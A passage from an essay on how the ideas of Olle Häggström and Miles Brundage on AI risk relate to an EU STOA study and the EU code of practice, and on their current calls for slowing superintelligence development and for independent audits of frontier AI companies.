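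Häggström's essay therefore supplied one STOA study with an example. Brundage's essay seems to have had even less influence. In the same study, Boucher describes a "Digital Athens" in which robots do the work and people are free to enjoy themselves, but he doesn't cite Brundage for it. He also writes that hopeful visions of AI that develops itself are "conspicuous by their absence", although two years earlier he had published Brundage's essay about highly advanced AI making humanity flourish. Brundage did, however, assume that people would keep control of the AI.

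The resemblance between Häggström's list and the code of practice is not evidence that the list influenced the code. Häggström took his list largely from Omohundro and Bostrom, whose ideas had reached many other researchers by 2025. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning who had been warning publicly about loss of control since 2023, helped lead the drafting of the code. These ideas are much more likely to have reached the code through him than through an essay from 2018. The timing also suggests that ChatGPT and the open letters of 2023 did more to change minds in Brussels than the workshop did.

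### What the two authors want now

Häggström's demands have grown. In June 2024, in *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety*, he reported a growing feeling among AI safety researchers that working on alignment was no longer enough and that people might also have to slow the development of more capable AI. He attributed this to forecasts that such AI would arrive sooner and to the lack of a convincing plan for alignment. The next day he added on his blog that the less hope we have of solving alignment, the harder we should try to agree not to build the machine.

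By the time of his talk in Lund, he wanted to pull the emergency brake on the most powerful systems so that alignment research could catch up. He also hoped to mobilise the public, since polls suggested many people already opposed creating superhuman AI. His 2026 essay was titled *Why we need to curb the reckless race toward superintelligence*.

Häggström's call for a delay follows from what he told MEPs. If alignment takes 30 years of work, people who started in earnest in 2018 would finish in 2048, and no delay would be needed if superintelligence arrived then. If it could arrive in 2030, they would need to delay it by 18 years, and by longer if they started late. He first asked for an early start on alignment, and now asks for a delay because he thinks too little time is left to finish the work without one.

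Brundage joined OpenAI in 2018 and later led its policy research. His main concern became how outsiders could check what AI companies say about themselves. In *Toward Trustworthy AI Development*, Brundage, Avin and colleagues (2020) proposed independent audits, rewards for people who find dangerous faults, and a system for companies to share information about accidents. He left OpenAI in October 2024, saying that neither the company nor any other leading developer was ready for AGI, and that the world wasn't either.

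In January 2026 he launched a nonprofit institute, AVERI, to promote outside audits of the leading developers, though it does not carry out audits itself. In *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), he and his co-authors describe four levels of assurance. The lowest resembles the limited testing that companies already allow, and the highest would be reliable enough for countries to base a treaty on. The EU's code is a small step in this direction, because signatories agree to let independent experts evaluate their riskiest models, unless they can't find suitable experts or can show that the model is as safe as one already assessed.

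In 2018 Brundage hoped that AI could help rivals cooperate by monitoring whether countries kept their promises. He now proposes a more practical kind of monitoring, in which people audit the companies that build AI. Häggström's emergency brake would need the same audits, because neither the United States nor China is likely to stop unless it can verify that the other has stopped too.
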